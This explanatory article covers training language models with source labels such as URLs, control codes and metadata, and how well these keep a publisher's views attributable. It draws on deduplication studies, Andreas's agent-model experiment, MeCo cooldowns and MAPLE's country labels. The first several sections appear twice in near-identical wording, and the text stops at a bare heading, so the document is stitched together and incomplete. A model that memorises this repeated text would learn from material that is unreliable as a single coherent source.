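# Training language models with source and author labels to keep viewpoints attributable

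## When a sentence in training text speaks for one author and when for many

A language model is a program that estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most of the information in the model comes from pretraining, in which developers run it over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust it after each prediction to raise the probability of the token that came next. The model learns grammar, chemistry and opinions about dogs in the same way, because they all help to predict the rest of a document.

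Every document in that body of text has metadata, such as its author, date, publishing site, web address and any reader votes. Standard pretraining leaves this metadata out. A source label restores some of it by attaching text or a special token to a training document to identify where the document came from, who wrote it, when, or how it scored. Source labels appeal to anyone who wants a model to distinguish one newspaper's opinion from a belief that millions of people share. How much the labels can add depends on how much about a document's source can already be inferred from the text alone.

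### From web page to plain text

Most of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes how the developers reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. They stripped out the page code, removed pages whose web addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, and dropped pages that were too short, too full of symbols or not in English. A page's web address can survive this process. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) notes that many corpora still include the address, but standard pretraining doesn't show it to the model.

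Other traces of origin are permanently lost. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, reports removing paragraphs that recur across the web pages and gives as an example the byline under all of one author's articles. A prolific writer's name is therefore removed because it appears under so many articles. For Reddit, the paper compared three formats and found that small models did better on benchmarks when each post and each comment was a separate document. The corpus uses that format, so models are trained on replies without the posts or comments they were replying to.

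Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with two texts about the chief executive of Apple, a meme ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") and a biography. A person reading either one knows how seriously to take it, whereas models, they write, "process all content as equivalent samples". That is a little too strong, because the two texts differ in style and a model can infer a lot from style. But it can't infer from style how many authors a text speaks for.

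### A thousand copies and a thousand people

Suppose a local newspaper runs an editorial arguing that dogs should be on a lead everywhere in the city park, and a thousand sites reprint it. In another city, a thousand residents each independently write the same thing about their own park. If the residents happened to use the editorial's exact words, the two bodies of text would be identical, and no training method could tell them apart. Real residents would choose different words, so the text contains clues about whether a view comes from one author or many, and it matters how reliable those clues are.

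Reprinting is common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a copy detector over 200,000 English news articles from 6,877 outlets and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They treat this as a lower bound because their sample left out most of the original collection. They then sorted 150 of the detected pairs by hand and with an AI assistant. Of these, 52 were wire-agency stories, 40 were shared between titles with the same owner, 22 were licensed syndication, and 27 were false matches on things like login pages. In an extreme case, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reported a cluster of 250,933 near-identical documents in *C4*, a widely used web corpus.

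Developers now delete most such copies, which partly answers the worry. The *Olmo 3* team cut their 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion by keeping one document from each cluster of near-copies, so the Gazette's editorial would probably count about once. But this method compares wording. When Metales and colleagues lightly edited 200 articles, the way a client newspaper edits wire copy, their text detector still linked 92% of them to the original. When three language models reworded the same articles, it linked none. A second detector, which compared names and figures instead of phrasing, caught most of the machine rewrites but only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had reworked a shared source. Deduplication can also undercount people who share a view, an error that gets less attention. If the thousand residents all paste the same sentence from a petition, and every one of them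 means it, deduplication leaves a single document.

Deduplication also leaves no record of how many copies of a text there were. *Olmo 3* acknowledges losing these counts, which it regards as a weak sign of quality, and later repeats selected documents that a quality classifier scored highly. The repetition that remains in training therefore reflects a judgement about prose and has little to do with how many people agreed.

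The evidence is mixed on whether an accurate count would change what a model asserts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four models on varying mixtures of true and false versions of the same simple facts. The models preferred the false answer more often as the false share grew, from 5–9% of cases when a tenth of the instances were false to 27–33% at half and more than 55% at nine tenths. Metales and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since a model that trained on every copy of a lie about an invented person absorbed hardly more of those lies than one that accepted each lie once (0.86 against 0.83). I think the two results need not conflict, because no other text contradicted the claims about invented people, and the learner rehearsed accepted claims from a buffer, so it saw each of them more than once. Training text usually does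 contain competing opinions, which makes the first experiment the closer analogue, though both used factual claims and small models.

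## When a sentence in training text speaks for one author and when for many

A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text before it. Most of what it learns comes from pretraining, in which developers run it over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust it after each prediction to give the token that really came next a higher probability. The model learns grammar, chemistry and opinions about dogs in this same way, because they all help it predict the rest of a document.

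Each document in that body of text has metadata, such as its author, date, publisher, web address and any reader votes, which standard pretraining leaves out. A source label is text or a special token that adds some of this metadata back to a training document. Such labels appeal to anyone who wants a model to distinguish one newspaper's opinion from a belief that millions of people share. How much the labels can add depends on how much of this information can already be inferred from the text alone.

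### From web page to plain text

Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls, supplies most of the raw material. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes how the team filtered 252.6 billion documents from it down to 38.8 billion. They stripped out the page code, checked web addresses against a blocklist of spam and adult sites, and dropped pages that were too short, too full of symbols or not in English. The web address can survive this processing, and Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that many corpora still keep it, although standard pretraining never shows it to the model.

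Data preparation can permanently remove other traces of origin. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, removed paragraphs that recur across web pages, and gives as an example the byline under all the articles by one author. This filter removes a prolific writer's name because it appears on so many pages. *Dolma* also compared three formats for Reddit data and chose to make each post and each comment a separate document, because small models did better on benchmarks with that format. A reply therefore reaches the model without the post or comment it answers.

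Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with two texts about the chief executive of Apple, a meme ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") and a biography. A person who reads either one knows how seriously to take it, whereas models, they write, "process all content as equivalent samples". This slightly overstates the problem, because the two texts differ in style and a model can infer a lot from style. But it can't tell from style how many people each text speaks for.

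### A thousand copies and a thousand people

Suppose a thousand sites reprint a local newspaper's editorial arguing that dogs should be on a lead everywhere in the city park, while in another city a thousand residents independently write pieces arguing the same thing. If the residents all happened to use the editorial's exact words, the two sets of text would be identical, and no training method could tell them apart. Real residents would choose different words, so the wording gives clues about how many people wrote the text, and distinguishing the two cases depends on how reliable those clues are.

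Reprinting is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a copy detector over 200,000 English news articles from 6,877 outlets and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They treat this figure as a lower bound because most of the original collection was missing from their sample. With the help of an AI assistant, they sorted 150 of the detected pairs by cause. Wire-agency stories accounted for 52, sharing between outlets with the same owner for 40, and licensed syndication for 22. Another 27 were false matches on things like login pages. Copying can be more extreme on the wider web, and *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports a single cluster of 250,933 near-copies in the web corpus C4.

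Developers now delete most such copies, which partly addresses the worry. The *Olmo 3* team cut their 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion by keeping one member of each cluster of near-copies, so the Gazette's editorial would probably count about once. But this method compares wording. When Metales and colleagues lightly edited 200 articles, the way a client newspaper edits wire copy, their text detector still linked 92% of them to the original. When three different language models reworded the same articles, it linked none. A second detector, which compared names and figures instead of phrasing, caught most of the machine rewrites but only 17% of the pairs in which two outlets had drawn on the same source in their own words. Deduplication can also discard real agreement, an error that gets less attention. If the thousand residents all paste the same sentence from a petition, and every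 one of them means it, deduplication leaves a single document.

Deduplication also removes the record of how many copies of a document there were. *Olmo 3* acknowledges this loss, describes duplicate counts as a weak sign of quality, and later repeats selected documents that a quality classifier scored highly. Much of the repetition in the final mix therefore reflects how highly the classifier rated the prose, and has little to do with how many people agreed with it.

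Whether an accurate count would change what a model asserts may depend partly on whether other text contradicts the claim. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four models on mixtures of true and false versions of the same simple facts. The models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases when a tenth of the instances were false, in 27–33% when half were, and in more than 55% when nine tenths were, so the share of the text mattered. Metales and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since a model that trained on every copy of a lie about an invented person absorbed hardly more of those lies than one that accepted each lie once (0.86 against 0.83). The two results are probably compatible, because no other text contradicted the claims about invented people, and the learner rehearsed accepted claims from a buffer, so accepting a claim once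 still meant repeated exposure to it. Opinions usually do have rivals, which makes the first experiment the closer analogue, though both used factual claims and small models.

Naming the sources does not automatically make a model weigh a claim by how many authors made it rather than by how often it appears. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person or thing, one attributed to a government agency and one to a social media user, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The experiment used only prompts, with no training. Adding a second copy of the user's table under the same user's name shifted the result by 30.04 points on average. Adding it under a different user's name shifted the result by 33.90, while listing both users above a single table shifted it by only 6.17. Most of the effect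 therefore came from repeating the text, and very little from the extra name. Metales and colleagues, who asked models for a verdict of true or false, found less uniform results. Llama 3.2 accepted none of 80 lies when three copies came from one outlet, but 71% of them when the copies came from three, so the names mattered a great deal in that case. Neither team tested a model that had been pretrained on text with source labels.

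### The encyclopedia with a committee for an author

Even when text doesn't show how many people hold a view, it can show a good deal about what sort of person wrote it. Andreas (2022) demonstrated this with a toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models*. In the experiment, an encyclopedia is written by a committee with equal numbers of three types of member. A-type members believe one set of propositions, B-type members believe a different set, and O-type members believe everything in both, including the contradictions. A single member writes each article and includes only propositions he or she believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long, and trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformers in current use) to predict them. The articles had no author labels.

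To predict well, the network has to work out who is writing. The best possible prediction has the form

p(next | opening) = Σₐ p(next | a) × p(a | opening),

where *a* runs over the three types of author. Some arithmetic shows how fast this settles. Assume that the A and B sets are equally large and have nothing in common, and that authors pick their propositions at random. At the start each type has a probability of one third. A single A-proposition rules out the B-types, and since an A-type was twice as likely as an O-type to write it, the odds are now two to one; the next proposition will come from the A set with probability 5/6. After five A-propositions in a row the odds are 32 to one and the probability is above 98%.

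The trained network behaved much like the calculation. When Andreas let it generate articles freely, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% were consistent with a B-type, and the remaining 36% mixed the two sets as only an O-type would. Given the network's internal state at the fifth token, a simple linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy on new articles. That is close to the best possible accuracy because, on the assumptions above and with one token per proposition, even a perfect classifier would misidentify the one in sixteen O-type articles that open with five propositions from the same side. Andreas could also steer the network by setting its starting state to the average state for A-type articles, which made it produce A-type propositions 89% of the time.

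Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model of this kind, as a whole, to hold a belief about any proposition; the beliefs belong to the individual authors it models in context. A fluent, consistent paragraph is therefore no sign that the model represents a single believer. When the network begins an article, the probability that it models a given type of author is that type's share of the training articles. If A-type authors write a third of the encyclopedia, the training set is the same whether there is one of them or a hundred. The network can therefore learn exactly which beliefs go together, but nothing in its training determines how many people hold them.

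The experiment assumes that each author writes alone and consistently. Product reviews come fairly close to this. Andreas cites work in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and one unit inside it predicted whether a film review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Much other text does not fit the assumption. A news report quotes both sides, a press officer writes what the employer wants, and, as Andreas notes, some web pages come from software with nothing to communicate. Real people also do not fall into three types, and the residents who agree about leads may disagree about everything else. Andreas suggests that even a small number of documents with explicit notes on their authors' beliefs and goals might help, which is in effect an argument for source labels.

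### Whose view it is, and whether anyone holds it

Who is speaking matters most to people who want to use text as evidence of what humans care about. Value learning means inferring what people want or think right from evidence such as their writing, choices or ratings. In a paper announced in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares started from the worry that a superintelligent machine would follow its program, which might fit human intentions poorly. He discussed how to build a system that learns what to value, including from labelled examples. Most work since has inferred values from behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that behaviour is too small a sample, because people care about much more than their actions can demonstrate. He proposes inferring some of a person's values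 from that person's other values.

Text looks like a natural supplement to evidence from people's decisions, since people also write about things they will never get to decide. But inferring one value from another works best when both belong to the same person. If the same resident writes "dogs belong on leads" and "the park needs more benches", the two statements together suggest somebody who wants a quiet place to sit. They suggest much less if they come from two strangers. Estimating the opinion of the whole city also requires knowing whether the text comes from one voter or a thousand, before anyone decides how much weight each voter should carry.

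A statement can carry the correct author's name and still not express that author's view, or anyone's. The Gazette's editorial states that dogs belong on leads, but its writer may not believe this and may have written it because the owner asked. *Values in the Wild* (2025) draws this distinction when extracting users' values from conversations with an AI system. Its prompt instructs the classifier to skip value-laden text that a user shares for editing but did not write.

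A model endorses a view when it presents the view as its own in an unlabelled answer, meaning one given when nobody has supplied a source label. Training can turn a stated view into an endorsed one without anybody intending it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a case of this as its main finding. The study's controls show how delicate the measurement is, because training on neutral replies alone moved three models' choices towards one positive belief by 13.9 to 24.4 points.

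### Selection, tracing and containment

Developers who train a model on the Gazette's archive, with the newspaper's web address in front of every article, might want three different things from the model.

Selection means that the model, given a source label, produces that source's view. If the Gazette's address precedes the question of whether dogs may run free in the park, the model answers that they belong on leads. Tracing means that the model, given a claim, names the source it came from. Given the claim that dogs belong on leads everywhere in the park, it names the Gazette. Containment means that a view learned under a label does not shift unlabelled answers. Asked about dogs with no address, the model answers as it would have if the Gazette had never taken a position. That answer may still favour leads if enough other text does, so a test of containment needs a comparison with a model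 trained without the editorial.

A model can succeed at selection, containment or tracing and still fail at the others. If it has come to favour dog leads whatever the address, it will pass a selection test with the Gazette's address but fail containment completely, so a selection test should include a second newspaper that disagrees. A model that learned nothing from the archive has perfect containment but cannot select any newspaper's view. Training with addresses also doesn't necessarily teach tracing. Gao and colleagues, for instance, score their model only on the words of the document, so it gets no practice at producing the address. And if forty newspapers said the same about dogs, the Gazette is at best one of forty right answers.

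Andreas's network shows a form of selection without tracing or containment. Steering it to A-type articles worked 89% of the time, which is the selection. The 98% identification result only resembles tracing, because it came from a separate classifier and the network itself had no means of naming an author. The design provided no containment, so when Andreas let the network write freely, the A-types' beliefs appeared in its articles roughly in proportion to their share of the encyclopedia.

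## How a model is trained with source labels

The network in Andreas's encyclopedia experiment had to infer the type of author from the text alone. A source label provides that information directly, and using one requires only small changes to ordinary pretraining. The developer takes a label from the record of where each document came from, puts it in front of the document, and decides whether to train the model to predict the label as well as the text. Researchers call this method conditioning because the model's predictions come to depend on the label. Some developers finish with a cooldown, a last stage of pretraining on text without labels, so that the model also works without them.

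### From the crawl record to the training text

Web crawlers record the address of every page they fetch, so using addresses as labels takes very little extra work. In their MeCo recipe (metadata conditioning then cooldown), Gao and colleagues shorten each address to its domain name, the part that identifies the site. The label for the English Wikipedia article on Bill Gates therefore identifies English Wikipedia but doesn't mention Gates. They write the label after the word "URL" and leave a blank line before the document.

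In standard pretraining, the Gazette's editorial about dogs might start like this:

```
Dogs belong on leads everywhere in the city park. Last Sunday
a spaniel knocked over a toddler beside the pond.
```

With its label, the same document becomes:

```
URL: gazette.example

Dogs belong on leads everywhere in the city park. Last Sunday
a spaniel knocked over a toddler beside the pond.
```

The label doesn't have to mean anything in advance. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, their models did just as well on benchmarks. The model evidently learns what a label stands for from the documents that follow it.

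A developer can also label text with a control token, a special item in the model's vocabulary. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) used such tokens, which they called control codes, to train an early large model on 140 GB of text. They assigned one code to each broad collection, such as Wikipedia, books or product reviews, and separate codes to individual Reddit forums. For one large collection of web pages, they also put each page's full address at the start of the text. Given the horror code and the opening "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a weeping spider. When the same opening followed the reviews code, it wrote that the knife did its job well and rated it 4.0.

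A model trains on sequences of limited length, so when a long document runs over into a second sequence, the rest of it arrives without its label. Keskar and colleagues use sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the collection's code at the start of each one. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) also repeats the label for each piece of a long document, with special tokens marking where the label begins and ends. Gao and colleagues use sequences of 8,192 tokens and start each one with a new document, which means discarding some text.

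Short documents raise the opposite problem, since several of them share a sequence. Gao and colleagues prevent the model from looking back from one document to another, which made training 25% faster for a model with 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). This also stops the Gazette's address from affecting the prediction of a soup recipe that comes after the editorial.

### Whether the label counts in the loss

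The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For each token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and each extra bit of loss means that the model gave the right token half as much probability. When a label precedes a text, the total loss has two parts:

−log p(label, text) = −log p(label) − Σₜ log p(xₜ | label, x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

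where xₜ is the text's t-th token. The first part depends on how well the model predicts the label, and the second on how well it predicts the text once it has read the label. Loss masking removes the first part, although the model still reads the label.

When a label starts a sequence, the model has no earlier text to predict it from and can only learn how common each source is. English Wikipedia supplies 0.256% of the documents in DCLM, the corpus Gao and colleagues used for their main experiments, so even a perfect model would incur a loss of log₂(1/0.00256), or about 8.6 bits, on each Wikipedia label. Gao and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that training on the label tokens slightly hurt performance, so they masked those tokens out of the loss from the beginning. Fan and colleagues also mask them, which keeps their loss comparable with that of ordinary pretraining.

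*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the AI company StepFun, describes a much larger model, with 196 billion parameters. StepFun put a readable metadata string in front of each training example, giving the type of content (such as code, book, paper or web), the language, the domain and the source. For approximately the first 3.8 trillion of about 17.6 trillion pretraining tokens, the model learned to predict the string as well as the text. After that, StepFun left the string in place but masked it from the loss.

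StepFun hypothesizes that the model had by then learned to use the metadata, so all further training could go into predicting the text. That is a reason to mask the metadata string eventually, but it doesn't explain why the model should predict the string at first. The model learns to use a label through the loss on the text, which both methods include from the start, and the MeCo models learned to do this without any loss on the label.

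Including the label in the loss also does little for tracing, which requires predicting the source from the text. When the label comes first, the model is trained to predict the source before it processes any of the text.

### How a label changes the prediction

When a corpus mixes several sources and has no labels, a model must keep estimating which source it is reading. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write the resulting prediction as a mixture:

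p(next word | context) = Σₛ p(next word | context, s) × p(s | context),

where *s* runs over the sources. The first factor is the probability that a given source would continue with this word. The second is the probability that the text comes from that source, judging by what the model has read so far. This is the calculation from Andreas's encyclopedia, with sources in place of types of author. A label makes the source known, so the second factor drops out and only p(next word | context, source) remains.

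Suppose that a corpus contains articles about a policy from two publishers. Publisher A supplies 80% of the documents and calls the policy good 90% of the time. Publisher B supplies the other 20% and calls it good 20% of the time. If a model has no label and no other clue about the publisher, its best estimate of the probability that an article will call the policy good is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

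Neither publisher calls the policy good 76% of the time. The figure also depends on how much each publishes. If A doubled its output without changing its views, the unlabelled answer would rise to 82%.

Now suppose the article has an opening that is six times likelier under B than under A, perhaps because of B's house style. Before the opening, the odds were four to one in favour of A. They are now six to four in favour of B, so the probability that B is the publisher has gone from 0.2 to 0.6. If the opening has no other bearing on the verdict, the new answer is

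0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

The model has only revised its estimate of who is writing and has learned nothing about the policy. The answer is 0.20 under B's label, with or without the opening, and 0.90 under A's label, even if the article starts in B's house style.

Castillo and colleagues regard the second factor as a weakness because whoever writes the context controls it. In their example, a few sentences in the style of Reddit could make a model continue like Reddit when the user wanted Wikipedia. The formula removes this influence, but a real model may still give some weight to a context that contradicts the label. The label is also text at the start of the same sequence, so Castillo and colleagues send theirs through a separate channel.

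A developer can also exaggerate the effect of a label when the model generates text. Fan and colleagues run the model with and without the label and combine the two predictions:

p(next word | context) × [p(next word | context, label) / p(next word | context)]^γ.

Setting γ to 0 gives the unlabelled answer and setting it to 1 gives the labelled one. Higher values exaggerate the difference between them, and the team mostly used 1.5. In the two-publisher example, applying that value to B's label and rescaling the results to sum to one gives a probability of about 0.07 that the article calls the policy good, compared with B's real rate of 0.20. Fan and colleagues warn that the adjusted numbers are no longer faithful probabilities. This may not matter to someone who wants a paragraph that sounds strongly like B, but anyone who wants to know what B thinks would get an exaggerated version of its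 views.

### Why a model learns to use a label at all

Putting a label in front of a document doesn't force the model to use it. Training favours using the label only if this improves the predictions, so the label has to carry some information about the next word that the context lacks. The standard measure of this is conditional mutual information:

I(next word; source | context) = H(next word | context) − H(next word | context, source).

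Here H is entropy, the average loss of the best possible predictor. The difference is how much the label can reduce the loss, and Castillo and colleagues use it to explain why their model learns to rely on its labels.

In the two-publisher example, how much a label reduces the loss depends on the text before the verdict. With no clue to the publisher in the text, the best unlabelled predictor has an average loss of 0.80 bits on the verdict, and labels reduce it by 0.28 bits, to 0.52. After the opening that B is six times more likely to write, the reduction grows to 0.38 bits, because it is less clear which publisher is writing. If the article instead starts with A's slogan, which A is, say, a hundred times more likely to print, the reduction falls to about 0.005 bits, because the slogan already makes it nearly certain that A is the publisher. If both publishers called the policy good equally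 often, a label would not reduce the loss on the verdict.

Over a whole document, a label also can't save more bits on average than its own entropy, which is 0.72 bits when there are two publishers with shares of 80% and 20%. Labels with few possible values therefore save little. Fan and colleagues compared three kinds of label on models with 1.5 billion parameters: the page's full address, a quality score from 0 to 5, and one of 576 combinations of topic and format. Only the address consistently made the training text easier to predict. A whole-number quality score can save at most 2.6 bits per document, and a choice among 576 combinations at most 9.2. A full address can save much more, especially if it contains part of the headline.

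*Beyond URLs* (2025), which extends these experiments to more kinds of metadata, reports that only fine-grained labels speed up pretraining. The limit on savings probably explains part of this result, but it can't explain all of it, because a label might also help a model organise what it learns without saving many bits. *Beyond URLs* finds some evidence of this, since even coarse labels made a document's topic easier to read from the model's internal state.

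A source's opinions account for very little of the loss, which matters for anyone who hopes to separate viewpoints. Gao and colleagues report a perplexity of 13.2 for their standard model with 1.6 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text, and this value corresponds to about 3.7 bits per token, or 3,700 bits for an article of a thousand tokens. Of this total, a label saves only 0.28 bits on the verdict. The Gazette's address also helps the model predict details that come up in every paragraph, such as local street names and the paper's way of writing dates. The model will probably learn these sooner and more reliably than the paper's position on dogs.

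Small publishers are also at a disadvantage because they provide few examples. In DCLM, the 2% of domains with more than 100 documents make up 65% of the data, and the other 35% comes from sites with 100 or fewer. A local newspaper could easily be one of these smaller sites, and only a few of its articles would mention the park.

Developers can make labels more helpful for prediction by changing the labels or the text. Castillo and colleagues change both. They compute each label from the passage that the model is about to predict, which makes the label very informative, and they splice together passages from the training data so that the preceding text is a poorer guide to what comes next. This encourages the model to rely on the label, but such a label describes what a passage contains rather than who wrote it.

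### Cooldowns and other ways to include unlabelled text

Most people who use a language model won't type a web address before their question, so a model for general use has to work without labels. Keskar and colleagues avoided this problem by designing their model always to have a control code. Gao and colleagues found that models trained with no unlabelled text did much worse when used without labels. The likely reason is that such models get little training in estimating p(s | context), the factor in the mixture formula that is needed when the source isn't given.

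MeCo handles this with a cooldown. In the main experiments, the model trains on 144 billion tokens of labelled text and then on 16 billion tokens without labels (the last 10% of the total). The cooldown continues the same run from the last saved state of the model and of the optimizer (the procedure that turns the loss into changes to the parameters). The learning rate, which sets the size of those changes, keeps falling on its original schedule. For the main corpus, the team used different documents in the cooldown so that the model wouldn't see repeats.

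Under the schedule the team describes, the learning rate is about 12% of its peak when the cooldown begins and 10% when it ends. The changes in this stage are therefore small, which may help explain why the models still respond to labels afterwards. Cooldown lengths of 10% and 20% gave similar results, while 30% did slightly worse. Gao and colleagues note that the best length may differ for other models and corpora.

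With this design, the model isn't ready for unlabelled use until the end of training, so the team had to give each intermediate version a separate cooldown of 16 billion tokens to follow its progress. Fan and colleagues avoid this by mixing 90% labelled and 10% unlabelled text throughout training, so that any intermediate version can work without a label. When Gao and colleagues tried the same proportions, the mixture performed slightly worse than the cooldown.

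The meaning of "unlabelled" also differs slightly between the two recipes. MeCo gives the model only the text, while Fan and colleagues' recipe keeps the two special tokens that enclose the label and leaves nothing between them. Anyone testing the default views of a model trained with the second recipe would need to include the empty pair, because the model has never trained on text without those tokens.

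A third method, used by developers of programming models, is to leave out labels at random. *StarCoder* (2023) describes three possible labels for a file: the name of its repository (the project it belongs to), the file's own name, and the project's number of stars from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Each label appears with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others, so about 51% of files have no label (0.8³) and fewer than one in a hundred have all three. To keep the model from relying too heavily on exact star counts, the developers sorted them into five bands, from zero to more than a thousand. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) simplifies the scheme by adding the repository name and file paths half of the time. According to both papers, the developers left out labels so that the model would also work without them.

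Recent work on code continues the practice. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) is an open recipe for a training stage that follows pretraining. It starts every file in its repository data with a header that gives the repository name and file path, and masks the header from the loss. It also removes licence notices from the files. These notices often name the copyright holder, so the model may learn which project a file belongs to but not who wrote it.

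These developers added labels for reasons other than keeping opinions attributable. A repository name helps to predict code, and StepFun cites research on data efficiency as its reason for adding metadata. *Step 3.5 Flash* gives examples of the content types and languages in its strings but no examples of sources, so "source" could mean a particular newspaper or a whole collection of web pages. A user could ask for a newspaper's view only if the label identified that newspaper. StepFun also describes the strings and its training schedule without mentioning a stage that omits the strings, so it is unclear how the model learned to work without metadata.

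Unlabelled text in the cooldown weakens containment. Suppose the cooldown contains unlabelled articles from publishers A and B in their original proportions. The best answer to the policy question is then 0.76, the same as if labels had never been used. A model trained without any of B's articles would answer 0.90. B's view has therefore lowered the unlabelled answer by 14 percentage points, because the model learned what the cooldown was meant to teach.

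In principle, a developer could choose the cooldown text with this in mind. Leaving out B would change the best answer to 0.90, and including equal amounts from both publishers would change it to 0.55. MeCo's cooldown uses another part of the same corpus, which should keep the proportions about the same. But the formula gives the answer a perfect learner would reach, and a short stage with a low learning rate might not move a real model that far.

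## Labels for publisher, place and date

In the two-publisher example, a perfect learner would give B's answer whenever it saw B's label. Real models learn imperfectly, and even a model never trained on labels may respond to one, because the words "Sri Lanka" at the top of a prompt are ordinary English. To measure the effect of labelled training, an experimenter must test the same label on two models that differ only in whether their training text had labels. The closest published experiment to this design is about countries.

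### One question in two countries

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) examines whether source labels in pretraining help a model choose the answer that fits the place. In the paper's opening example, a model that always answers "September" when asked when the school year starts is right about the United States but wrong about Australia and India, although its training data probably included the correct answer for all three.

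They trained pairs of models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. The two models in a pair had the same data, architecture and optimizer. One of them saw each article's web address, country and continent before the headline, while the control model saw only the headline and the text. With these labels, the Gazette's editorial would look like this:

```
URL gazette.example/opinion/dogs-on-leads
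COUNTRY United Kingdom
CONTINENT Europe
TITLE Dogs belong on leads
CONTENT Dogs belong on leads everywhere in the city park. ...
```

To test the models, the team built LocalNewsQA, a set of 18,700 multiple-choice questions about 17 countries. Most of the questions name the country. The other 1,700 leave it out, and each of these has different correct answers in two countries. A language model wrote the candidate questions, automatic filters discarded those without supporting evidence, and three annotators then checked a sample, accepting 46 of 50 ambiguous questions. One question concerns a province that expands kindergarten for four- and five-year-olds, and the model has to choose the names that news coverage would use for the two years. The answer is "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States. (The word "province" already points to Canada, so the wording isn't always as neutral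 as the team intended.)

The ambiguous questions allow a test of paired switching, in which the model gets the same question under two labels and must change its answer to match the label. The team's main measure compares the scores the model gives the two answers. "JK-SK" must score higher under the Canadian label and "Pre-K-K" under the American one. A model that prefers the same answer both times fails, even though it is right for one country.

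| Model size | Label in the prompt only | Label in training and prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% | 1.74 points |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% | 2.77 points |

Without a label in the prompt, every model scores zero, because the two versions of the question are then identical.

Labelled training helped at both sizes, but most of the switching at 3 billion parameters came from the label in the prompt. The control model, which had never trained on labels, still switched almost 90% as often as the labelled one. This is understandable because the prompts name the country in the label and then repeat it in a plain sentence, such as "Answer for Sri Lanka, not a different country." The experiment therefore measures what labelled training adds to a clear instruction. This is a demanding and useful test, since anyone can write such an instruction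 without retraining a model.

The additional 2.77 points amount to about 47 of the 1,700 pairs. The team trained each model once, so nobody knows how much the result would vary between runs. They averaged the scores over five orderings of the answer options, but that removes a different source of noise. The direction of the effect is fairly credible because it is the same at both model sizes. The claim that the effect grows with scale is weaker. The gain in points is larger at 3 billion parameters, but it falls from 29% to 13% as a share of the control model's score, and the prompt wording also differs between the sizes.

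A switching rate of 24% is low, since a model that ranked the two answers at random, independently under each label, would switch correctly 25% of the time. The models are probably not just guessing, because on the ambiguous questions the 3-billion-parameter model with labels throughout chose the right answer 9.2 points more often than the one with no labels. But separating knowledge from noise would also require knowing how often the models switched in the wrong direction. On a stricter measure, which requires the right choice out of four options under both labels, the larger labelled model succeeded on only about 9% of the pairs.

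Tests of public models suggest that the effect of a label depends a good deal on factors other than labelled training. The team tested Qwen2.5-3B but did not train it. Adding the label to its prompt increased switching by 25.3 points, about the same as for the team's own labelled model of that size. The increase was 16.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and only 3.6 points for the newer Qwen3.5-4B.

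Later training can also weaken the effect. After the team tuned their models to follow instructions, the switching advantage of the larger labelled model over its label-free counterpart fell from 25.1 to 13.6 points. This may be partly because the team put invented addresses and arbitrary countries in front of general-purpose instructions, so these labels carried no information about the text that followed.

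### What the web address contributes

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained five models with 1 billion parameters on different combinations of address, country and continent. They compared the models by perplexity on held-out news. The address alone did nearly as well as all three labels together. Country or continent alone did worse, and adding either to the address changed little.

A web address often indicates the country, since 42.7% of those in the training data contain a country code such as "uk" or "lk". Unlike a country label, it also identifies the outlet, which probably explains some of its advantage. This advantage is encouraging for anyone who wants to select a publisher's view, although lower perplexity might only mean that the model has learned the phrases and subjects each outlet uses most.

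Labels didn't make up for missing text. When the team left one continent out of the training data, perplexity on that continent's news rose whether or not the model had labels. The same limit applies to communities that publish little. A label can help a model organise the training text about them, but it can't supply their views if they hardly appear in the data.

Because the recipe has no cooldown, labelled training makes the model slightly worse in ordinary use, where text has no labels. In a further pair of models with a different architecture, the labelled model had a perplexity of 9.33 on text with labels and 10.45 on text without them, while the control model scored 9.97 on the unlabelled text.

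### Opinions that differ by place

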